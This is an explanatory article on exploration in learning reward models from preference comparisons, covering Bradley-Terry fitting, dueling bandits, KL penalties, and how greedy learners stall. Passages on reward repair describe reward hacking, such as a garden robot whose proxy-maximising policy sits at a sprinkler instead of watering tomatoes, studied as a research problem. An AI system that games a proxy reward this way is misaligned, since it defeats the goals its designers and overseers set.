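# Exploration in learning reward models from preference feedback: when active querying is needed

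## How does a learner build a reward model from comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system for tasks whose goal is hard to write down. No one has a formula for a good summary or a convincing backflip, but most people can pick the better of two attempts. RLHF gathers such choices, fits a scoring function to them, and trains the system to score well. Its early successes were in video games and simulated robotics, and the release of ChatGPT made it famous. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

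A person compares only the two behaviours shown, so what the system learns depends on which pairs it shows. If it keeps showing behaviours it already scores highly, it may never show a better one. Deliberately showing unfamiliar behaviours can prevent this, but it uses human answers, which are slow and costly to collect. Researchers who study exploration in reward learning ask when these extra comparisons are necessary and how to choose them.

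### The loop

A *policy* is the rule or model that produces behaviour; for a language model, it is the distribution over responses to a prompt. In each round, the policy produces two behaviours and a rater gives a *preference label*, a judgement of which is better. The learner refits its *reward model*, the function that scores behaviours, to the labels gathered so far, then retrains the policy to produce behaviour with a high score. The retrained policy produces the next pair.

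*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this loop to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds to answer. They could also call two clips equally good, which split the label evenly, or say that they could not compare them, which removed the pair from the data. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough to learn most of the tasks. So little feedback was enough because the reward model provided the reward for nearly all of the agent's interactions with its environment, while raters judged less than 1% of them.

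*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compares several schedules for collecting comparisons and training language models on them. In offline RLHF, the starting model generates every pair before any training begins, so what the policy learns can't affect which pairs are compared. Periodic RLHF collects new pairs from the improved policy after every 400 batches of 64 prompts, then retrains from scratch on all the data gathered so far. Online RLHF makes small adjustments to both the reward model and the policy after each batch of 64 prompts.

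### From answers to scores

To turn choices into scores, the learner needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to predict how often the stronger player wins from the difference in points.

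Fitting the reward model means adjusting r until the predicted probabilities match the labels. The usual measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single label is

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Suppose the reward model scores a one point above b, which means it predicts that a rater will pick a with probability 0.73. If the rater picks a, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater picks b, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Each label pushes the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave the other answer, so picking a widens the gap with a strength of 0.27 and picking b narrows it with a strength of 0.73. Over many labels for the same pair, the pushes balance when the predicted probability matches the observed frequency. If raters pick a in 73 cases out of 100, the fitted gap settles near 1. Raters' inconsistency is useful here because it reveals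 the size of the gap as well as its direction.

The formula uses only differences in score, so adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. The absolute level is therefore arbitrary and has to be set by convention. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have a mean of zero; *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses a fixed calibration policy as the zero point. The reliance on differences also matters for exploration. If raters compare A with B and C with D, but never compare responses across the two pairs, the labels leave open whether C is better than A. A neural network will still score all four by generalising from whatever features the responses share, and those scores may be wrong.

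The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. If a scores one point above b and b scores one point above c, then a must score two points above c, and raters should prefer a to c 88% of the time. But real preferences can be cyclic, with raters preferring a to b, b to c, and c to a. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) cites the single-scale restriction as the reason for treating preference learning as a game instead, without assigning each option a single score. Raters also make mistakes, even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

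### How to update, and what to ask

Each round requires deciding how to update the models after an answer and which pair to show the rater. Researchers can change how they make one decision without changing the other. Christiano and colleagues updated the reward model with the loss above. To choose pairs, they trained several reward models on different random samples of the labels, drew many candidate pairs, and sent the rater those on which the models' predictions varied most.

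Three terms describe how a learner chooses which pairs to compare. *Passive sampling* means asking about whatever pairs the current policy produces. In the online RLHF of Asghari and colleagues, for example, the policy writes sixteen responses to a prompt, and the rater sees two of them picked at random. A *greedy learner* acts on its current best estimate and ignores its uncertainty, for instance by always comparing the two responses with the highest scores. *Active querying* means choosing comparisons for the information their answers could provide. Asghari and colleagues also built an active version, which uses a model of uncertainty about the reward to guide the selection.

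Passive and greedy learners can end up querying nearly the same comparisons. Once a policy has been trained hard to maximize the reward model's scores, most responses sampled from it at random already score highly. Active querying does not guarantee an improvement. When Christiano and colleagues chose pairs at random instead of by disagreement, performance improved on some tasks.

### Bandits, with and without scores

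The standard model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines. Each machine, or "arm", pays out at its own unknown rate. Suppose one machine has paid out in 60 of 100 pulls and another in 1 of 3. Pulling the first is *exploitation*, the use of what the gambler already knows. Pulling the second is *exploration*, since it has a worse record but could still be the better machine after so few pulls. The gambler needs to explore enough to avoid missing the best machine for good, without wasting too many pulls on bad ones.

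A learner with preference labels sees only which of two options won, not a payout for each. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys this setting, known as the *dueling bandit*. In each round, the learner picks two options, or arms, i and j and observes a winner, with arm i winning at some fixed, unknown probability q(i, j). The closer the margin q(i, j) − ½ is to zero, the harder it is to tell which arm is better. In a *contextual* dueling bandit, each round also brings some background information. This is the usual theoretical model of RLHF on language models, with the prompt as the context and the possible responses as the arms.

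### Regret and query complexity

*Regret* is the total value lost by not choosing the best option from the start. In a dueling bandit, the learner chooses two arms per round, so a common definition of a round's regret is the average of the margins by which the best arm beats them, where a margin is the probability of winning minus 0.5. Suppose arm A is best and beats B 60% of the time and C 80% of the time. Comparing A with B then adds (0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.05 to the regret, and comparing B with C adds (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2. Comparing A with itself adds no regret but gives the learner no information.

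*Query complexity* is the number of preference labels an algorithm needs to reach a stated result, such as identifying the best arm with 95% confidence. Every comparison counts as one label, so the duel between B and C adds as much to query complexity as the duel between A and B, even though it adds four times as much regret.

A learner that can act without asking may need far fewer comparisons than rounds. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that keeps every preference function compatible with the answers so far and lists the action that each would rank first. If the list has one action, the algorithm takes it without asking. If it has several, the algorithm requests a comparison. When the best action leads all others by a clear gap Δ, the number of comparisons grows roughly as 1/Δ²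 and barely increases with the number of rounds T.

The saving disappears when gaps are small. Sekhari and colleagues proved that if a learner's worst-case regret stays within the order of √(AT), for A actions and T rounds, then on some problem it must ask a number of questions proportional to T. The problem in their proof has a gap of √(A/T), which for four actions and 10,000 rounds is a lead of 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. A learner with this guarantee has to keep asking because it cannot rule out gaps this small.

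Learning problems also differ in when performance starts to count. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast a drug trial with the testing of a face cream. The trial's subjects are ill, so each poor treatment does harm, and the aim is to keep regret low during learning. The cosmetics firm cares only about the formula it finally sells. Bubeck and colleagues proved that these aims conflict: the smaller the upper bound on regret during learning, the larger the lower bound on the expected error of the final choice. A learner that keeps regret as low as possible tries inferior arms only a logarithmic number of times, while the fastest long-run improvement in the final choice requires trying every arm a fixed share of the time. This result applies to long runs, but they found that with small or moderate budgets, strategies designed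 for low regret can also make the better final choice.

A preference learner can aim to behave well while it learns or to end with a good policy. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) gives one algorithm with a setting for each aim. In the first setting, regret grows only about as fast as √T, where T is the number of rounds. In the second, the algorithm may behave badly in every round, so regret grows in proportion to T, but the final policy falls short of the best by an amount that shrinks like 1/√T. For a company that pays contractors to label responses before a model's release, the final policy matters more, since a terrible response costs no more to label than a good one. When the raters are users who came for help, each poor response also fails to give a user that help.

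### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model may predict 50% for a pair because raters find the two responses equally good and would keep splitting their votes, or because its training data included nothing like these responses, even though raters would nearly always prefer one of them. The uncertainty that more labels would remove is called *epistemic uncertainty*. The rest is rater noise, the inconsistency of the people answering.

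Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, gives a 95% confidence interval for how often one arm beats another. If arm A has won 60% of its duels with arm B, the interval excludes an even match after about 185 duels. If A has won 80% of its duels with arm C, about 21 are enough. More duels narrow the interval further, but B still wins 40% of its duels with A.

A learner that queried only pairs with predictions near 50% would use many labels on ties. Comparing the predictions of several reward models can help avoid this. If all of them predict 50%, the pair is probably a close call. If some predict 90% and others 10%, the existing labels leave the preference uncertain, and a new label could resolve it. However, models trained on overlapping data can agree and all be wrong. Christiano and colleagues called their version a crude approximation and would have preferred to select queries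 by the expected value of the information.

### The KL penalty

Training a language model purely to maximise a learned score tends to go wrong, because the policy drifts towards responses unlike any that raters compared, where the scores are unreliable. The usual remedy is a *KL penalty*, a training cost for moving the policy π away from a *reference policy* π_ref, normally the model as it was before RLHF. Training then maximises

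E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the response, and KL the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective has an exact form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its score, and Z(x) only makes the resulting probabilities add up to one. For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with a reference probability of 90% and B with 10%. If the reward model scores B one point higher than A, the probability of B rises to 23% with β = 1 and to 99.96% with β = 0.1.

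Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) solved this formula for the reward in *Direct Preference Optimization* and got r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when Bradley-Terry subtracts one score from another. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore replaces the score in the cross-entropy loss with that log-ratio and fits the policy directly to the preference labels, with no separate reward model. DPO is simpler to run, but Asghari and colleagues found that the methods they tried without a reward model could not compete with their online RLHF, which has one.

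Under passive sampling, β also affects which pairs raters compare next, because those pairs come from the policy it shapes. Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores B one point below A. With β = 1, B still makes up about 4% of responses, so raters will soon have chances to correct the error. With β = 0.1, B appears only about once in 200,000 responses.

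## Why can a learner stall when every answer confirms its ranking?

If a policy produces a response only once in 200,000 tries, raters will hardly ever see it, so a mistaken low score for that response can last indefinitely. Meanwhile, raters may answer hundreds of questions about other responses and agree with the reward model every time. The learner has then *stalled*, meaning that further answers no longer change which response it ranks first, even though a better one exists.

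A learner can stall even if it collects fresh comparisons from its latest policy. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey of training methods, notes that fresh comparisons expose ranking mistakes that a fixed dataset would miss. But the learner still gets labels only on what it produces, so such methods mostly reshape its existing behaviour and do little to widen its range.

### Repairing a proxy reward

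A *proxy reward* is a reward function, written by hand or learned so far, that may differ from what the rater wants. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a handwritten proxy and use preference labels to fix it. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), scores each step of behaviour as

repaired reward = proxy reward + g

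where g is a correction that a neural network learns from the labels. A proxy with only a few wrong values can still produce terrible behaviour, so fixing those values may take far fewer labels than learning a whole reward function from scratch.

In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the repaired reward and compares its behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy, such as one that imitates a handful of human demonstrations. The rater sees one trajectory, a complete run of behaviour, from each policy. PBRR then relearns g from all the labels so far, using a loss with three terms:

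L = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻

L_pref is the usual cross-entropy loss. L⁺ discourages changing a pair's rewards if the original proxy already ranks that pair as the rater does. L⁻ applies to pairs the proxy ranks wrongly, and favours lowering the loser's reward over raising the winner's.

The two penalties suit an *optimistic* proxy, which may overrate bad behaviour but does not underrate good behaviour. The learner then only has to lower the ratings that are too high, and the best option will eventually rank first.

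Roughly, the learner changes nothing when the rater agrees with the proxy, and otherwise lowers the reward of the option the rater rejected until the ranking matches the answer. The algorithm follows this rule only loosely, because its penalties are soft and fade over time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set both penalty weights in their experiments to 10 divided by the number of labels that agree with the original proxy. The weight is 10 after one such label and about 0.03 after 361, which is the number of labels PBRR collects per round in one of the test tasks.

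PBRR can also fall back on comparing more uncertain policies, which gives it a regret bound. The experiments and the following example leave this option out.

### Four options, one of them untested

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a small problem in which PBRR gets stuck. A single decision leads to one of four end states, s1 to s4, and the reference policy always picks s3. With illustrative numbers, the scores develop like this:

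| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Proxy at the start | 10 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| After the rater picks s3 over s1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| After the rater picks s4 over s3 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The learner starts with s1, which has the highest proxy reward, and compares it with the reference policy's s3. The rater prefers s3. This contradicts the proxy, so the learner lowers s1's score to just below s3's, say to 1.5. Now s4 has the highest score, so the learner compares it with s3. The rater prefers s4, which matches the proxy's ranking, so the learner changes nothing. The next round repeats the same comparison and gets the same answer. The learner keeps choosing s4 and never compares s2, which is worth 10, so it loses 5 points each round.

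The proxy has two large errors here, and the learner corrects only one. The proxy overrates s1, which puts s1 at the top of the ranking, so the learner tries it and the rater rejects it. The proxy also underrates s2, so the learner doesn't query it and the error remains. The same asymmetry affects any learner that queries only its top-ranked options.

A mistake by the rater would not help. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the rater picks s3 over s4 about 12% of the time. Suppose this happens in the second round and the learner lowers its score for s4 to 1.7. Then s3 has the highest score, so the learner and the reference policy both choose it. From then on, the learner compares s3 with itself and loses 7 points a round.

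A single comparison of s4 with s2 would end the stall. The rater prefers s2 to s4, s4 to s3, and s3 to s1, so the three answers together put all four options in order. Any scores that agree with all three answers must put s2 first, for example −0.5, 1, 0 and 0.5 for s1 to s4. The learner must refit all the scores together. If it only lowered s4 to 0.5, s3 would rank first with a score of 2. The penalty L⁺ works against the full refit because the proxy was already right about s4 and s3, so the penalties must be weak enough for the answers to override them.

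Asking about random pairs would eventually include this comparison, but slowly. Only s2 is truly better than s4, so under the simple rule no other pair can displace s4. With four options there are six possible pairs, and finding the right one takes six tries on average. With 1,000 options it takes about 500,000.

### The same answers in a different world

Suppose s2 is worth 4 instead of 10. The learner asks the same questions and gets the same answers, but this time s4 is the best option, and the learner finds it after one label.

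Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved that in problems like this one PBRR can be much faster than asking about random pairs. Their theorem covers n options in which the proxy ranks a bad option first and the truly best option second, and the reference policy picks an option better than the bad one. PBRR needs only one answer to demote the bad option, which moves the best one to the top. A learner that compares random pairs makes no progress until it draws the bad option. Each question has a 2/n chance of including that option, so the average wait is n/2 questions, or 500 when there are 1,000 options.

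The theorem also assumes that the reference policy's option has the second-highest true value. That assumption fails when s2 is worth 4 and s3 is worth 3, but PBRR still succeeds because the part of the proof about PBRR requires only that s3 be worth more than s1.

A learner that has seen only these answers cannot tell whether s2 is worth 4 or 10. Its labels are the same in both cases, so any method of fitting them must give the same result. To do better, the learner needs either another question or some outside reason to think s2 is good.

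Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove a general version of this limit in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* If preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, minimising the cross-entropy loss on unlimited data recovers the correct preference probabilities, but only for pairs compared in the data. For other pairs, the result depends on how the comparisons connect.

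Comparisons form a graph with a dot for each option and a line between any two options that a rater has compared. If every option has its own free score, Pukdee and colleagues' measure of connectivity is zero exactly when the dots fall into separate groups with no lines between them. Their bound on the error in score differences is inversely proportional to this measure, so it is infinite when the measure is zero. In the stalled example, lines connect s1, s3 and s4, but s2 has no lines. Comparing s4 with s2 connects all four.

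Comparing s2 with s1 would also join them, but it would be a poor choice because s2 could beat s1 without being better than s4. A rater who sometimes errs reveals the size of a gap, as the previous section explained, but large gaps are hard to measure. If s2 were only as good as s4, it would still beat s1 in 99.3% of comparisons. Even a learner that knew this figure exactly would need about 450 wins in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that s2 is better than s4. A single direct comparison of s2 with s4 would give the right answer 99.3% of the time.

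Pukdee and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simulation with 16 items. They varied how strongly the sampling of losing items favoured those with high or low scores. At both extremes, connectivity was low and the learned scores ranked pairs poorly. But high connectivity did not guarantee good rankings, because some true scores are so close together that even small errors reverse their order.

### Ordinary cross-entropy has the same blind spot

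A learner can stall whether it ignores answers that agree with the proxy, as PBRR does, or learns from every answer, as ordinary cross-entropy does. With cross-entropy, an agreeing answer provides information only about the two options in the pair.

Each label changes the scores in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's answer. *COPR* (2023), a paper on continual preference learning, shows through its derivatives that a label raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by equal amounts. If each option has its own score, no other score changes.

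In the stalled example, s4 leads s3 by 4 points, so p is 0.982 and 1 − p is 0.018. A training step of size one raises s4 from 6 to 6.018 and lowers s3 from 2 to 1.982. The score of s2 stays at 1, so s2 falls slightly further behind s4. If the rater never errs, the gap between s4 and s3 keeps growing, though more and more slowly.

With a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model, s4 wins only 88% of the time, and each of the occasional wins for s3 moves the scores more than a win for s4 does. Over many labels, the gap shrinks from 4 to 2. The two scores always move by equal amounts in opposite directions, so if we ignore the one old answer about s1, they settle at 5 and 3, which happen to be their true rewards. The learner then has the correct scores for both options it compares, but it still rates s2 at 1 instead of 10.

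Using ordinary cross-entropy from the start leads to an even worse stall. The first answer, s3 over s1, then raises s3 as well as lowering s1. Their scores start at 2 and 10 and meet at 6, so s3 must end above 6 to match the answer. This puts s3 in first place, ahead of s4, which has a score of 6. The learner now favours the reference policy's own choice. Each further question compares s3 with itself, so the learner learns nothing more and loses 7 points a round. Even if s2 were worth only 4, this learner would never reach s4, which PBRR's rule finds after one answer.

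### When options share features

So far, each option has had its own score, and changing one score has not affected the others. A neural network computes every score from the same parameters, so a label about s3 and s4 can also change s2.

Suppose a reward model scores a response by taking a list of numerical features, φ, and multiplying each by a learned weight. After a comparison, one training step with step size η changes the score of any third response z by

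η · (1 − p) · φ(z) · (φ(winner) − φ(loser))

The score of z rises if its features align more with the winner's than with the loser's, and falls if they align less. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) derives the same pattern for language-model reward models, assuming the network's internal features stay fixed and only the last layer is trained. To overtake s4, however, s2 has to gain more than s4 does, so it needs even more of whatever distinguishes s4 from s3.

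For example, suppose the four options are answers to a question, and the correction g is a weight w times the number of sources an answer cites, which is one for s3, two for s4 and five for s2. A rater who always picks s4 over s3 raises w. Each unit of w adds 5 points to s2 but 2 to s4, so s2 ranks first once w passes 1.67. Shared features can therefore end a stall without anyone asking about s2.

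But w would need about 240 training steps of size one to get there, because the reward model already predicts the rater's answer with 98% confidence and each answer therefore changes w only slightly. Comparing s4 directly with s2 would get it there in one step, because the reward model gives the rater's choice in that comparison a probability of less than 1%.

The same features could also make matters worse. If s2 cited no sources, its score would stay at 1 while s4 pulled further ahead. If the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model instead of always choosing s4, w settles at −2 because the proxy exaggerates the gap between s4 and s3. This lowers the score of s2 to −9. Whether shared features help the learner find the best option depends on how that option resembles the others, and the learner cannot check this without asking about that option.

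The features also affect how much a learner gains from a good question. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Distance Distracts* that the size of an update depends on the prediction error, 1 − p, and on the distance between the two responses in the network's final layer. If a correct program and a nearly identical one with a fatal bug lie close together, a label on them changes the model only a little, even when the model ranks them wrongly. Two very different responses can cause a large update even when the model already ranks them correctly. Xie and colleagues rescaled the updates to cancel the effect of distance, which improved accuracy by more than 5% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test suite for reward models.

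Experiments on real preference data give some idea of how far reward models generalise. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, using features from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested all four models on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following comparisons, with a stronger reward model providing the correct answers. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82% accuracy, while training on two safety-focused datasets gave 74% and 75%, still well above chance. But average accuracy is weak evidence about whether a learner will stall, because a reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still underrate the one response that matters most.

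### Two stalls in a gridworld

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that learning stalled in a small simulated garden, where a robot has to water tomatoes. The true reward function rewards the robot for its first visit to each tomato. The proxy also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appear watered. A policy that maximises the proxy walks to the sprinkler and stays there.

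One stall occurred with residual reward modelling, a method from *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025). Like PBRR, it adds a learned correction to a proxy, but it uses ordinary cross-entropy and has no reference policy. In the garden, the first policy headed straight for the sprinkler and passed three tomatoes on the way. Some runs watered more of these tomatoes than others did, and the simulated rater always preferred those runs. The correction therefore raised the reward for that part of the garden, and the next policy went there again. The tomatoes in the top half never appeared in a comparison.

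In the version that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested, this learner chose its questions actively, picking the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most, as Christiano and colleagues did. But all the candidate runs came from the current policy, and choosing the most informative pair cannot help if every run in the pool goes to the same corner.

Cao and colleagues reported strong results for the same method on simulated and real robots. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the proxies in those tasks already led the robot towards its goal. One proxy rewarded a robot arm for moving its gripper towards an object and the object towards its target, so even a flawed policy produced useful comparisons. Cao and colleagues also found that proxies learned from demonstrations did slightly worse on the arm tasks, which they attribute to policies that stayed too close to the demonstrations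 and explored too little. However, they found the method robust to proxies with a reversed meaning, and it is less clear how a helpful proxy could explain that.

The other stall occurred when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran PBRR with ordinary cross-entropy in place of its own loss. The reference policy in the garden visits only three tomatoes. In the early rounds, the rater usually preferred its runs to those of the learned policy, so training with cross-entropy raised the reward for wherever the reference policy went. The learned policy began to go there too and ignored the tomatoes on the right-hand side. This is a larger version of the four-option example with s3 in first place. Restoring both penalties fixed the problem, and in this task either one alone was enough.

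One learner in the garden, which built its reward model from scratch, failed without stalling. It saw many pairs in which the run with more tomato visits won. After 1,800 labels, it rewarded every visit to a tomato, including repeat visits, and its policy kept returning to the same plant. Further labels changed its behaviour, and its performance rose and fell from round to round.

These explanations come from inspecting policies in one toy environment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that similar things happen in their three larger tasks (pandemic policy, insulin dosing and traffic), but the policies there are harder to interpret.

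### What a settled policy guarantees

A learner that has stopped changing its policy may have stalled or may have found the best option. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved that in either case, PBRR's policy is at least as good as the reference policy. Their theorem applies in any round in which the best policy for the repaired reward is the same as in the round before, and it rests on several assumptions:

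- The rater never errs, and prefers the trajectory whose decisions gave up less value compared with an optimal policy.
- In each round, the rater compares every trajectory that the learned policy can produce with every trajectory that the reference policy can produce, and both sets are finite.
- The repaired reward agrees with every answer so far, under the same rule for how raters choose.
- The two penalties fade to zero, and PBRR does not use its exploration fallback.
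- All trajectories begin in the same state. This costs no generality, since one can always add an artificial starting state.

If the policy is the same as in the last round, the rater has already compared it with the reference policy, and the repaired reward agrees with those answers. The policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so under that reward none of its trajectories is worse than any of the reference policy's. The rater ranks these pairs the same way, so the same must hold under the true reward.

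In the four-option example, this guarantees a true reward of at least 3, the value of s3. The learner gets 5 and could have had 10.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that a settled policy no longer engages in reward hacking (scoring well on a proxy at the expense of the true goal). Under one of their two definitions, hacking occurs when the policy that maximises the proxy does worse than the reference policy, and the theorem rules this out. Under the other, it occurs when switching between two policies raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The theorem rules this out only for a switch between the learned policy and the reference policy. In the example, switching from s2 to s4 raises the repaired reward from 1 to 6 and lowers the true reward from 10 to 5.

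The experiments meet only some of the assumptions. They leave out the fallback and let the penalties fade, as assumed, but the simulated raters make mistakes and judge a trajectory by its total reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether people would judge whole trajectories by how much value the decisions in them gave up.

The proof shows something stronger than the theorem states, which is that every trajectory of the settled policy is at least as good as the best trajectory the reference policy can produce, not just its average. If the reference policy in the example picked among all four options at random, its average reward would be 4.5, but the learner would have to end up at s2, because the rater would have compared s2 with whatever the learner favoured. A poor reference policy that tries every option can therefore give a stronger guarantee than a good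 one that always picks the same one.

Similarly, in practice, PBRR's performance stayed largely the same when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced their reference policies with randomly initialised ones. But comparing against random behaviour is far from exhaustive. A run in the garden lasts 100 steps with four actions available at each, which allows about 10⁶⁰ sequences of actions, and each round sampled 19 runs from the reference policy.

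## When does a learner succeed without deliberate exploration?

A greedy learner can sometimes succeed without deliberate exploration. It may learn from the value of a mediocre option that a better one exists, or it may face such varied situations that it ends up trying every option. A KL penalty can also keep a policy producing responses that its reward model underrates. Theorists have proved guarantees for greedy learning in each case, but only under conditions that preference learning often fails to meet.

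### Options that give themselves away

Suppose a gambler knows that the payout rates of two slot machines add up to 100%. If one machine pays 40% of the time, the other must pay 60%, so the gambler should switch to it without having tried it. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out exactly which problems let a learner discover in this way that its current choice is not the best one.

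In this setting, each choice earns a noisy numerical reward. The learner knows that the true reward function f\* belongs to a finite class F, but not which member it is. After some initial trials, a greedy learner repeatedly finds the function in F that best fits the rewards so far and picks the option with the highest reward under that function.

A suboptimal option a is *self-identifiable* if it is suboptimal under every function f in F with f(a) = f\*(a). Knowing the exact value of a is then enough to conclude that it is not the best option. A problem is self-identifiable if all its suboptimal options are.

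If a problem lacks this property, F must contain a *decoy*. This is a function f_dec with best option a_dec such that

f_dec(a_dec) = f\*(a_dec) < f\*(a\*)

where a\* is the truly best option. The decoy gives the correct value for a_dec but wrongly ranks it first. In the four-option example, a function that values s2 at 4 instead of 10 and is right about everything else is a decoy, because it ranks s4 first and correctly values it at 5.

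Slivkins and colleagues proved that greedy learning succeeds on self-identifiable problems and fails on all others. On self-identifiable problems, regret grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds, whatever the initial trials were. On the others, a learner that starts with one trial of each option has some chance of picking the suboptimal option a_dec in every later round, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

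For the failure to occur, the initial trials of the other options must happen to give rewards close to what the decoy predicts, and the average reward of a_dec must stay close to its true value forever. The decoy then fits the data best, so the learner picks a_dec, and the reward is again consistent with the decoy. The two required events are independent because they involve different options, and each has a positive probability.

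The proof shows only that the probability of failure is at least some very small number, but the actual probability can be large. Suppose one slot machine pays out 60% of the time and another 50%, and a gambler tries each once. There is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that the better machine pays nothing and the worse one pays. The worse machine's average will then always stay above the better machine's average of zero, so a greedy gambler never plays the better machine again.

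On a self-identifiable problem, the learner can't keep picking a suboptimal option for long. Because F is finite, functions that disagree about an option's value differ by at least some fixed amount, so enough trials of the option determine its value exactly. The learner can tell from that value that the option is suboptimal, and drops it. The same reasoning applies to any algorithm that stops picking an option once it is confident of the option's value and can tell from it that the option is suboptimal. Slivkins and colleagues give greedy learning little credit for its successes because it succeeds only on problems that any reasonable algorithm would solve.

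Such problems are also rare. Slivkins and colleagues found decoys for almost all reward functions in several standard families, including those in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. Shared features can end a stall, but a learner can still stall on most reward functions in this family. For example, suppose an answer has two features, politeness and detail, each scored +1 or −1, with true weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A polite, detailed answer is worth 1.0 and a polite, brief one 0.6. A learner that keeps giving polite, brief answers learns only that the politeness weight minus the detail weight is 0.6. The decoy weights 0.3 and −0.3 fit equally well, and they make the polite, brief answer the best one.

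### Comparisons hide more than rewards do

Slivkins and colleagues exclude problems in which the learner never observes its reward, which rules out learning from preference labels. The failure argument should still apply, since it needs only a wrong reward function that predicts the same feedback as the true one for every question the learner keeps asking. But comparisons make it harder to tell from an option's own feedback that the option is suboptimal.

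Suppose the learner in the four-option example knows that the best option is worth 10, but not which option that is. If it observes rewards, it sees that s4 is worth only 5, rules it out, and moves on until it reaches s2. If it only compares s4 with s3, it can learn at most that s4 is 2 points better. That difference fits the true values of 5 and 3, but it also fits 10 and 8, which would make s4 the best option, so knowing the best value does not help.

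Knowing a difference in reward would help the learner. If it knew that the best option beats s3 by 7 points, it could rule out s4 after finding that s4 beats s3 by only 2. With enough labels, it could tell these leads apart, because a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks the better option 88% of the time when the lead is 2 points and 99.9% of the time when it is 7.

### Variety in the contexts

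In the four-option problem, the learner faces the same choice every time. But a doctor choosing between two drugs sees a different patient each time, and the drug that looks better for one may look worse for the next. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) proved in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* that this variety can replace exploration.

In their model, a vector x of features describes the patient, each drug i has an unknown weight vector w_i, and the expected reward of drug i is x · w_i. Their main condition, *covariate diversity*, requires that for every vector u,

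λ_min( E[ x xᵀ · 1{x · u ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀ > 0

The indicator 1{x · u ≥ 0} keeps only the patients on one side of a boundary. The smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, measures how much those patients vary along the direction where they vary least. A greedy doctor prescribes drug 1 whenever x · (ŵ₁ − ŵ₂) is positive, where ŵ₁ and ŵ₂ are the current estimates of the drugs' weights, so the doctor's choices always split the patients along such a boundary. If the condition holds, then wherever the boundary falls, the patients on each side vary enough for the doctor to learn the weights of the drug they receive.

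The learner therefore keeps getting the data that would correct a wrong estimate. The information about each drug grows in proportion to the number of patients, so the estimates converge. Bastani and colleagues proved that the greedy learner's regret grows only as log T, the best possible rate for this problem. The proof also assumes that patients for whom the drugs work almost equally well are not too common.

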